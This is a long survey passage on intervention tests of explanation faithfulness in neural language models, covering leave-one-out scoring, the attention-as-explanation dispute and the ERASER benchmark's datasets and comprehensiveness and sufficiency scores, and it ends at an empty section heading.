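# Intervention Tests of Faithfulness and Evidence Use in Neural Language Models, and the ERASER Benchmark

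## Background: rationales, faithfulness and the intervention criterion

An intervention test checks whether a language model relied on a particular part of its input. The tester removes or changes that part, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Researchers in natural language processing use such tests mainly to check explanations. A model labels a text, a method picks out words as the reason for the label, and the tester checks whether those words mattered. The best-known standard version is *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that combines seven datasets with two scores, one for removing the chosen words and one for keeping only those words. Both scores remain in use, for example in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of language models with some of their layers removed.

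The law can require an explanation to be accurate. In the United States, a lender that denies an application must tell the applicant its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the rules require these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Lenders now use machine learning models for some of the scoring. If a model's explanations were inaccurate, a lender could give a harmless reason for a denial that was in fact based on a protected characteristic.

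### A film review with three highlighted words

Suppose that a classifier reads this review: "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and the last scene is a moving triumph." It outputs "positive" with probability 0.9, and the words "superb", "moving" and "triumph" are highlighted. The highlighting alone does not show that the classifier relied on those words, since a program could find words of praise in a dictionary without running the classifier. An obvious test is to delete the three words and run the classifier again. A fall in the probability of "positive" to 0.4 would suggest that the words mattered, while a fall to only 0.88 would suggest that they did not.

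Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that a neural language model can calculate with. A classifier built on such a model outputs a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability. The probabilities add up to one, so if the only classes are "positive" and "negative", 0.9 for "positive" leaves 0.1 for "negative".

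The highlighted words are a rationale, the part of the input that someone offers as support for the output. Select-then-predict models pick a rationale first and then predict from it alone. More often, the classifier reads the whole text, and an attribution method then scores each token's importance to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes such an explanation as a list of numbers a₁, …, aₙ, one for each of the n tokens. The highest-scoring tokens, three in the example, serve as the rationale.

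Three attribution methods come up again and again in this research.

Attention weights set how much of each other token's vector the model mixes in when it updates a token's vector. Many researchers have read a large weight as a sign of importance, but each vector usually already carries information from neighbouring tokens, so a weight at the position of "superb" also applies to information from the words around it.

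A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a token's vector changes very slightly. Deleting a word is a much larger change, so the gradient may not predict its effect.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for scoring the words in a text. LIME deletes random sets of words, records the classifier's output for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in that model.

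LIME therefore works by removal. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods all simulate the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they examine, and how they turn the results into a measure of influence. Researchers thus often use the same kind of operation to produce an explanation and to grade it. A method that selects words by deleting them will probably do well on a test that also deletes words, so comparisons between LIME and attention may favour LIME.

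### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output, from its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the model's highlights with highlights that people made, or by asking people what they think.

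An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or plausible without being faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example that looks faithful but is not at all plausible. Their classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. For one post, LIME picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with religion. Yet "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts belonged to the class "Atheism", so the word was a very good clue. (The classifier was a support vector machine, not a neural network, but the point does not depend on that.) These counts show what the classifier could have learned, not what it did with this post, but they make the odd explanation much easier to believe.

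Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate plausibility without faithfulness with a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then comments on a classifier's outputs. Given the film review, it might write that the reviewer admires the acting and the last scene, and most readers would accept this. But the generator has learned how people justify such labels, and nothing in its training ties its sentence to the calculation that produced 0.9. The sentence might be true of the classifier, but there is no guarantee that it is.

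In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge in trained image classifiers. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added cues that matched the correct label during training, such as a coloured square in the corner. They trained some of the networks so that their explanations would highlight the clothing. Agreement between explanations and clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the cue no longer predicted the label rose by 1.6 points at most. Training that showed the networks the clothing without its surroundings raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Neither more plausible explanations nor more robust networks were reliably associated with higher faithfulness in removal tests. These results come from small synthetic images and may not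 apply to text, but they show that training can make explanations much more plausible while changing the network's behaviour rather little.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. People can judge whether the highlighted words are good reasons for the label, but that is a test of plausibility. Comparison with human-marked rationales has the same defect, because the marks record how a person would decide. The problem is clearest when the model errs. If a classifier labels a hostile review "positive" because of an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation has to include that word, so it will agree poorly with a sensible annotator's marks.

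Measuring whether people work better with the explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight is random by design. In practice, the more common risk is that explanations lead users to worse decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) cites studies in which people found the explanations of large language models persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

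Researchers cannot directly compare an explanation with a neural network's true reasoning, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy, as Sun observes. These proxies can differ in what they take an explanation to claim. Shanklin and colleagues note that a rationale can mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted words, or that those words are enough to support it. ERASER's two scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, correspond to these two claims respectively, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that the scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) starts instead from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they want researchers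 to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

### The intervention criterion

Removal tests draw on the intervention criterion, under which a model uses an input feature only if changing that feature changes the output. Let f(x) be the model's output for the text x, and let x′ be the same text with only that feature changed. If the model uses the feature, then f(x′) differs from f(x).

Testers draw two different conclusions from this idea:

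- The output changed, so the model used the feature.
- The output did not change, so the model did not use the feature.

Because the criterion is worded with "only if", an unchanged output implies that the model did not use the evidence, but a changed output does not imply that it did. That second inference requires the converse of the criterion, which many testers assume without saying so. A person could consistently accept the criterion and reject its converse, or the reverse. In the film review, a tester who sees the probability fall from 0.9 to 0.4 and concludes that the classifier used the three words relies on the converse. A tester who sees it fall only to 0.88 and concludes that the classifier ignored them relies on the criterion itself. Critics have challenged both inferences.

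The criterion also leaves the tester to decide what counts as the output. If deleting a feature lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.6, the probability has changed but the predicted label has not, so the verdict depends on which of the two the tester uses. The tester must also choose what to put in the feature's place. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that "important" has no meaning until the comparison input is specified. Deleting "superb", covering it with a blank symbol and replacing it with "dreadful" are three different changes, and a classifier may respond differently to each.

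The underlying idea is much older than neural networks. Covert and colleagues trace it to the method of difference, one of John Stuart Mill's rules for finding causes, and to what psychologists call subtractive counterfactuals, in which people judge an event's influence by imagining the situation without it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on the philosopher James Woodward's more recent interventionist account of causal explanation. It requires that an explanation of a model make testable claims about what would happen if someone altered the state in question. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly treat highlighted words as claims about which words matter, so a tester can erase the highest-scoring words and expect the decision to change, or erase the lowest-scoring ones and expect it to stay the same.

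*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applies the idea to information inside a language model rather than to words in the input. It starts from the intuition that if a model uses a property for a task, such as a word's part of speech, then removing that property should make the model worse at the task. The experiments erased properties from the model's internal vectors and measured how well it still predicted words. The results did not support the common assumption that if a property is easy to read off the vectors, the model uses it. A later study, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), adds that the loss of performance must be greater than the loss from removing the same amount of random information. This control matters just as much when the intervention removes words, because deleting any three words from a short review might lower the probability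 somewhat.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Without its three highlighted words, the review reads "The plot is thin, but the acting is and the last scene is a." The real reviews used to train a classifier probably contain very little text like this. Hase and colleagues call an input out-of-distribution when it does not come from the distribution of the training data. Removing words tends to create such inputs because the words of a sentence depend on each other. Deleting one often breaks the grammar, and keeping only the rationale leaves a few loose words. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) gives this risk as the reason for adding gentler scores, computed by randomly blanking out parts of a token's vector instead of deleting the token.

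A mask token, a special symbol that stands in for the missing word, does not remove the difficulty. Hase and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that BERT, a language model, has been trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the tester replaces it with the mask token and subtracts the new probability from the old one. But the mask token never occurred in the sentiment data, so the classifier could not learn from them how to label it. Its output for the token depends largely on other things, such as the random numbers from which training started. Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a probability of 0.95 for "positive". If it gives the mask token 0.7, the importance of "superb" is 0.25. If another training run had given the mask token 0.3, the importance would be 0.65, even with the probability for "superb" still at 0.95.

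A fall from 0.9 to 0.4 in the film review therefore has at least two possible causes: the loss of the praise and the strangeness of the remaining text. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that large language models may also refuse the task when the input is unnatural, and may keep predicting a sentiment after the tester has removed every word that expressed one.

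## Erasure experiments before ERASER and the dispute over attention

Researchers were explaining language models by removing parts of the input several years before ERASER. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words, single numbers in a word's vector, and hidden units (the numbers a network computes between its input and output). They measured how much worse the network did without each one.

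### Leaving out one word at a time

The simplest way to score words by removal is leave-one-out scoring:

1. Run the model on the full text x. Note the label y that it predicts and the probability of that label, f(y | x).
2. Delete the word at position i and run the model on the remaining text, x₋ᵢ.
3. Note the new probability of the same label y, even if the model now prefers another label.
4. Subtract the new probability from the old one.
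5. Put the word back and repeat the procedure with the next word.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, defined the score as g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ). If deleting "superb" from the film review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.8, "superb" scores 0.1. A negative score means the model became more confident without the word. Scoring a text of n words this way takes n extra runs of the model, so Feng and colleagues estimated the scores from gradients, which takes a single forward and backward pass.

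Li and colleagues used a variant that scores each word by the relative rise in the model's loss on the correct label, −log P(correct label), when the word is deleted. They tried this on sentences from film reviews with three networks that read text word by word. Deleting "masterpiece" scored 104 for the most accurate network, a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, 32 for a one-directional LSTM, and 3.3 for a plain recurrent network. They took such gaps as a sign that LSTMs are better at focusing on words of sentiment. That may be so, but some of the gap could come from confidence, because the score divides by the original loss, which is tiny when the model is confident and right. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.5 scores about 68, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 scores only about 3.

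Because the score is computed with the correct label, it measures whether a word helps the model to be right, which made it useful for finding errors. In the negatively labeled sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", deleting "revelatory" cut the loss by 90%. The network had presumably treated praise for the performance as praise for the whole film.

Another of their experiments shows that a removal test may correctly identify what a model relies on but reveal little about what the task requires. They trained classifiers to recognise features of words, such as part of speech, from ready-made 50-number vectors called GloVe. Erasing the 31st number did by far the most damage on almost every task. When the researchers removed that number and trained again, the 26th became dominant. After they removed both, a retrained classifier labelled parts of speech with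 91.4% accuracy, compared with 91.2% originally. The first classifier did depend on the 31st number, but the remaining numbers also contained the information it needed.

Redundancy also distorts leave-one-out scores. If a review contains three words of praise and any two are enough for a confident "positive", deleting one at a time will give all three low scores. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the label. Long texts have too many combinations to try, so they trained a second network to choose the deletions, rewarding it more for changing the label with fewer words. On hotel reviews, a classifier with attention needed fewer deletions than a bidirectional LSTM, whose deletions sometimes included passages about the wrong aspect of the hotel. They concluded that the classifier with attention was easier to interpret. They supported this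 with sample reviews rather than counts, and deletions that look wrong to a reader may still be faithful to the network.

### Deleting the unimportant words

Feng and colleagues reversed the procedure, repeatedly deleting the least important word and stopping just before the prediction changed. If the importance scores were accurate, the remaining words should have been the ones that mattered. They tried this on three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), answering questions about an image, and judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. They shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, image or first sentence intact.

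One SQuAD paragraph described how Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. After the deletions, only the word "did" was left of the question, and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Reductions like this were common, with SQuAD questions shrinking to 2.27 words on average and the sentences in the inference task to 1.5. People scored 31.7 out of 100 on the shortened SQuAD questions and 80.6 on the full ones. When asked to choose between a shortened question and a random selection of the same number of words from the full question, they chose the shortened one only 53.7% of the time.

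A removal test that keeps only the rationale and gives higher scores for smaller drops in probability would score "did" above the complete question, because removing the other words raised the probability. High confidence on the remaining words is therefore weak evidence that the model based its original answer on them.

Feng and colleagues mostly blame the models rather than the importance scores. Another paragraph named the practice sites of two football teams, and the question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. Without that word, a reader could not tell which team the question meant, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. An explanation that left "Broncos" unhighlighted would be faithful to the model but not plausible to a reader.

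That defence is less convincing after several deletions, because the importance scores can change a great deal with each one. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted. The model's response to "did" may therefore be poor evidence of how it processed the full question.

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" attributes these results to overconfidence, since ordinary training does not teach a model to be unsure about fragments. The models were then trained further to give uncertain outputs on the shortened inputs. After this training, the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52, and the average length of the shortened SQuAD questions rose to 4.97 words. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, from 77.4% to 78.0%. Two models can thus perform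 about equally well on normal text and behave very differently in a removal test. The extra training may also have changed how the model reads full questions, so the experiment does not show that only its handling of fragments changed.

### The case against attention

By this time many researchers were explaining models with attention weights, which required no extra computation. Li and colleagues had called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", at least for tasks such as translation. Jain and Wallace (2019) quoted this remark without the qualification in *Attention is not Explanation*, presenting it as the common view, and tested that view.

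The classifiers in this dispute used a simple form of attention. An encoder, usually a bidirectional LSTM, turns the T words of a text into vectors h₁, …, h_T. The attention layer gives each vector a weight αₜ, and the weights add up to 1. The output layer receives only the weighted sum, Σ αₜhₜ. A heat map of the weights shows how much each position contributed to that sum, but a bidirectional LSTM can mix information from any other word in the text into each vector.

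Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained predictions, its weights should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out score, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the IMDb film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for leave-one-out. Across all their datasets, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the LSTM mixes information from different words.

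Kendall's τ compares the ranking of every word, including dozens of irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise. "Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges this, but points out that gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, even though the same noise affected that comparison. The paper also treats neither measure as ground truth. Leave-one-out is itself an attribution method, so disagreement with it does not prove that attention is at fault.

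Jain and Wallace's other experiment became more famous. If attention weights explain a model's output, very different weights should give a different output. To test this, they kept the rest of the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. They either shuffled the weights at random or searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the original weights emphasised "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 for "positive". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

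Such alternatives existed for a large share of texts, but not all. In hospital notes that indicated diabetes, a few words revealed the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them substantially changed the output.

Working independently, Serrano and Smith (2019) gave attention an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, not whether they explain the role of the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the others so that the total was again 1, and ran the rest of the network. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk in a way that never happened in training, giving the rest of the network unfamiliar input.

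Zeroing the largest attention weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one, which gives some support to attention as a measure of importance. But the effect was often small. In models that attend to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text, removing the top sentence changed the predicted label in only about 9 to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. The authors suggest that this is because texts repeat themselves. For example, a question about sport may signal its topic in several sentences, any of which is enough.

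They then zeroed weights from the top of a ranking downwards and counted how many had to be removed before the label changed. A good ranking should need few. Ranking by attention usually did better than a random order, but ranking by the gradient did better still. For every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the label sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. For some combinations of model and ranking, the median text kept its label until nearly all the weights were zero, which can leave a list of several hundred words, too long to explain much.

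In models without an encoder to mix information between words, far fewer removals were enough to change the model's decision, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result with the simpler encoder. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator". They tested only text classification and only the final attention layer.

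### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but raised three objections to the experiment that used alternative attention weights.

Their main objection was that a network computes attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately. Jain and Wallace therefore never showed that any trained model would produce such weights. A second objection was to the demand that an explanation be unique. Attention may offer one explanation among several, and it is no surprise that many weightings of 179 words, the average length of an IMDb review, lead to the same single number. Finally, nobody had measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, so it was unclear how unusual the alternative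 weights were.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, and ran them on six of the same datasets.

They first fixed all the attention weights to be equal. On two sets of news texts, this barely changed the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1), which went from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets because attention cannot explain much when it is not needed. The F1 score fell more on IMDb (0.902 to 0.879) and on the diabetes notes (0.775 to 0.706).

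Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random seed. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the attention weights were much the same across the models. On notes from patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely from seed to seed, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less impressive.

For the third test, they built a simpler network that processes each word on its own, and forced it to use attention weights from outside the network. If an LSTM's attention weights pick out informative words, they should help this network too.

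| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained as an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The figures are F1 scores. The ordinary LSTM's weights gave higher scores than the simple network's own learned weights on all four datasets, although the differences on SST are tiny.

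The last row comes from the fourth test, which corrected the flaw they had found in Jain and Wallace's search. They trained a complete second LSTM to match the first one's outputs while making its attention as different as possible from the first one's. A single set of parameters had to produce the alternative weights for every text, which proved harder than choosing weights separately for each text and gave less extreme results. For a review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread it over several.

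Even so, the adversaries largely succeeded. On IMDb, the one in the table scored 0.905 with its own LSTM, matching the original model, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should make people cautious about using attention to find the one true explanation of a prediction. But they stressed that the adversary's weights guided the simple network poorly, except on the anemia notes, and concluded that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter.

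That conclusion seems right, but it is about the words rather than the model. Weights that work well in the simple network mark words that are informative about the label, but this does not show that the LSTM relied on those words. The adversary's results can even count against attention as an explanation. Its LSTM classified reviews very well with weights that were of little use to a network that processed one word at a time. The LSTM's vectors probably carried information from elsewhere in the review, which was Jain and Wallace's reason for distrusting heat maps.

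Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that rival explanations matter if an explanation must be faithful, but argued that they are no objection if it need only be plausible, in which case the right test is to ask people.

### What the dispute left open

Neither side clearly won. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary of the reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter warned against any single verdict and advised researchers to test their own model and task. Others tried to improve attention. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, described it as stuck "in a limbo" and added a word-level objective to the training of recurrent networks. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reported that attention often fell heavily on punctuation, which is not even a plausible explanation,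 and proposed a modified LSTM. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), some researchers asked why the faithfulness of attention mattered when other importance measures already existed.

The practice continues in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which repeats the argument that attention can be one explanation among several, then tests its own explanations by removing the sentences with the most attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) more cautiously treats attention as a sign of where information is routed, not whether the model uses it. The study told language models not to say a certain word. In cases with a strong pull towards that word, its mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the models said the word and 0.012 when they avoided it.

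The early experiments were also hard to compare. Wiegreffe and Pinter reused Jain and Wallace's data, but the studies otherwise had little in common, even when their datasets shared a name. Jain and Wallace's IMDb reviews had two classes, while Serrano and Smith's had ten, where a prediction can change just by moving from eight stars to nine. One team reported relative loss, another the length of the shortened question, and others rank correlations or the share of weights removed before the label changed. A new attribution method could do well on one measure and badly on another, and there was no agreed way to choose between them. None of the five studies checked its scores against passages that people had marked as evidence. Later in 2019, Jain and Wallace were among the researchers who released ERASER, whose datasets include human-marked rationales.

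## The ERASER benchmark: data, scores and first results

ERASER stands for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning. DeYoung and colleagues at Northeastern University and Salesforce released it in November 2019 and published it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020. They took inspiration from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks that had driven rapid progress in language models by giving everyone the same data and scoring methods.

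DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER from seven existing datasets. They converted the datasets to one format and paid annotators to fill some of the gaps in the marked evidence. Each example has an input, a correct label, and a rationale that supports the label.

### The seven datasets

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Examples | Is all the evidence marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a treatment in a clinical trial raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 4,761 | 9,889 | In part of the test set |
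| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 10,661 | In part of the test set |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 | 2,000 | In the whole test set |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 110,190 | More or less |
| MultiRC | Decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 | 32,091 | More or less |
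| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a commonsense question | 28 | 10,917 | More or less |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither | 16 | 568,939 | More or less |

Input lengths vary greatly across the datasets, and so does the share of the input that the rationale covers. In the training data, the rationale makes up about 1.3% of a trial report but 27% of a CoS-E question.

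Most of the rationales came from the datasets' original annotators, who did not all follow the same rules. In e-SNLI, annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence if the second followed from it, and at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other. If neither was the case (the label "neutral"), they could highlight words only in the second sentence. A model presumably has to use both sentences to predict "neutral", so a faithful explanation may well include words that the annotators were not allowed to highlight.

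BoolQ is an exception. Its creators generated the questions from Wikipedia passages but did not keep the articles. DeYoung and colleagues searched a Wikipedia archive from December 2018 for the closest match to each passage and dropped the question if the match was poor. The matching passage, 110 tokens long on average, serves as the rationale.

An annotator who has found one clear sentence of praise in a review has little reason to look for another. The resulting rationale justifies the label but may leave out other evidence. DeYoung and colleagues call a human rationale comprehensive if it contains all the supporting evidence. They considered this more or less true of four datasets already, and hired people to mark the missing evidence in some of the test texts of the other three:

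- **Movie Reviews:** two fluent English speakers marked each of the 200 test reviews, spending about five minutes on each.
- **Evidence Inference:** four medical professionals marked 125 articles, with one person per article. An article took 31 minutes on average and cost about $13.
- **BoolQ:** three crowd workers marked each of 199 articles. They took 21 minutes on average and received $1.50, a low rate that the researchers had not intended.

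In the validation data for Movie Reviews, the original rationales cover 7.5% of the text and the comprehensive ones cover 19.1%. For Evidence Inference, the share rises from 1.4% to 4.5%. A model scored against the original rationales can therefore lose points for highlighting genuine evidence that they leave out.

DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well annotators agreed with each other, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Average κ ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 on FEVER, although the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. They did not measure agreement on Evidence Inference, where they trusted the annotators' expertise.

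### Measuring agreement with people

ERASER has three measures of how well a model's rationale matches a human one. A model might highlight "superb" and "moving triumph" in the film review, while a person marks "acting is superb" and "a moving triumph".

The overlap F1 compares the model's phrases with the person's. For each pair of phrases, the tester divides the number of tokens they share by the number that appear in either, a ratio called intersection over union. A ratio above 0.5 counts as a match. "Moving triumph" and "a moving triumph" share two of three tokens, so they match, while "superb" and "acting is superb" share one of three and do not. Precision is the fraction of the model's phrases that have a match, and recall is the fraction of the person's phrases that have one. Both are 0.5 here, so F1, their harmonic mean, is also 0.5.

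Token F1 compares single tokens rather than phrases. All three of the model's tokens are among the person's six, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67.

Attribution methods score every token instead of choosing a few, so ERASER evaluates them by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The tester goes down the ranking, calculates precision and recall at each point, and takes the area under the curve. The area is 1 if every token the person marked ranks above all the others. A random ranking of a long text scores roughly the share of marked tokens, such as 0.014 on Evidence Inference and 0.074 on BoolQ. On the short questions of CoS-E, a random ranking reached 0.594, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without the random baseline for the same dataset.

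### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Agreement with people is a test of plausibility. For faithfulness, ERASER removes the rationale from the text, or removes everything else, and runs the model again. Let y be the label that the model predicts for the full text x, and let r be the rationale. As before, f(y | x) is the probability of y, and x∖r is the text without the rationale. The two scores are:

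comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x∖r)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r)

Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full film review, 0.30 without the highlighted words, and 0.85 for the highlighted words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both are good results. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, because a low score means the rationale is sufficient.

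Now suppose another method highlights only "acting is superb". The probability is 0.75 without this phrase, because "a moving triumph" is still there, and 0.88 for the phrase alone. Comprehensiveness is then only 0.15, but sufficiency improves to 0.02. The phrase and the rest of the review are each enough to support the prediction.

Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident without the rationale, which DeYoung and colleagues call counterintuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. A negative sufficiency score means the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so this counts as an excellent result, but Feng and colleagues' experiments with shortened questions suggest that it can also result from overconfidence on fragments.

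Both scores draw on earlier work by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), they asked annotators to highlight the evidence for each label and used the highlights as additional training data. ERASER adopts their idea of a contrast example, a copy of a text with its rationale removed, about which a classifier should be less confident. ERASER uses contrast examples for testing rather than training, and the rationales it removes come from a model or an attribution method instead of a person.

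The idea of scoring comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately follows *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019), which studied select-then-predict models. These models can select a rationale that is sufficient for the prediction but omits other useful evidence. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues trained an adversary to predict the label from the words left out. The rationale selector learns to leave as little useful evidence as possible in those words.

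ERASER uses the existing model to measure comprehensiveness instead of training an adversary, which changes what comprehensiveness means. An adversary trained on the leftover words may find evidence in them that the original model never used. ERASER's score measures how the original model responds to those words, which is closer to the question of faithfulness. But that response may also depend on how the model handles text with words removed.

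### Averaging over several lengths

An attribution method gives every token a score, so someone has to decide how many tokens make up the rationale. ERASER's simplest answer is to take as many as people mark on average in that dataset. On CoS-E, for example, this would be about seven tokens out of 28. But a method might do well with seven tokens and badly with three, so DeYoung and colleagues also average over five lengths: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

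AOPC = (1 / (|B| + 1)) × Σₖ [f(y | x) − f(y | x∖rₖ)], for k = 0 to |B|

|B| is the number of lengths, here five, and rₖ contains all the tokens up to the k-th length. For k = 0 the rationale is empty and nothing changes. Suppose that the probability of "positive" falls as follows:

| Share of tokens removed | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

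The drops add up to 1.35. Dividing by six, not five, gives an AOPC of 0.225. Dividing by five would have given 0.27.

The sixth term limits the score. If the model starts at a probability of 0.90 and removing 1% of the tokens reduces it to zero, the AOPC is 5 × 0.90 / 6, or 0.75, the highest possible score for that text. A less confident model has a lower maximum, so comparing comprehensiveness between models is risky.

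DeYoung and colleagues define the average for sufficiency "analogously". Read literally, this makes the first term the drop when the model is given no text, which may be large. That term is the same for every ranking of the tokens, so it shifts the scores without changing which attribution method does best.

The five lengths also correspond to very different numbers of tokens across datasets. The top 1% of an average trial report is about 48 tokens, while the top 1% of a CoS-E question is less than a third of a token. Depending on how the software rounds, the smallest rationale for such a question may be empty or may be the same single token as the next-smallest rationale.

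The measure comes from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which compared heat maps for image classifiers. The researchers divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image, and replaced the squares with random values. They used 5,040 images from each of two test sets, and replaced squares in random order as a baseline. ERASER adapts the measure to text by deleting tokens, and it takes five large steps rather than many small ones.

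One advantage of ERASER is that it needs only ten extra runs of the model per text, five for each score, while leave-one-out scoring needs one for every token. ERASER also avoids retraining the model after each removal, an alternative that DeYoung and colleagues mention and that takes far more computing.

### Results for models that select a rationale

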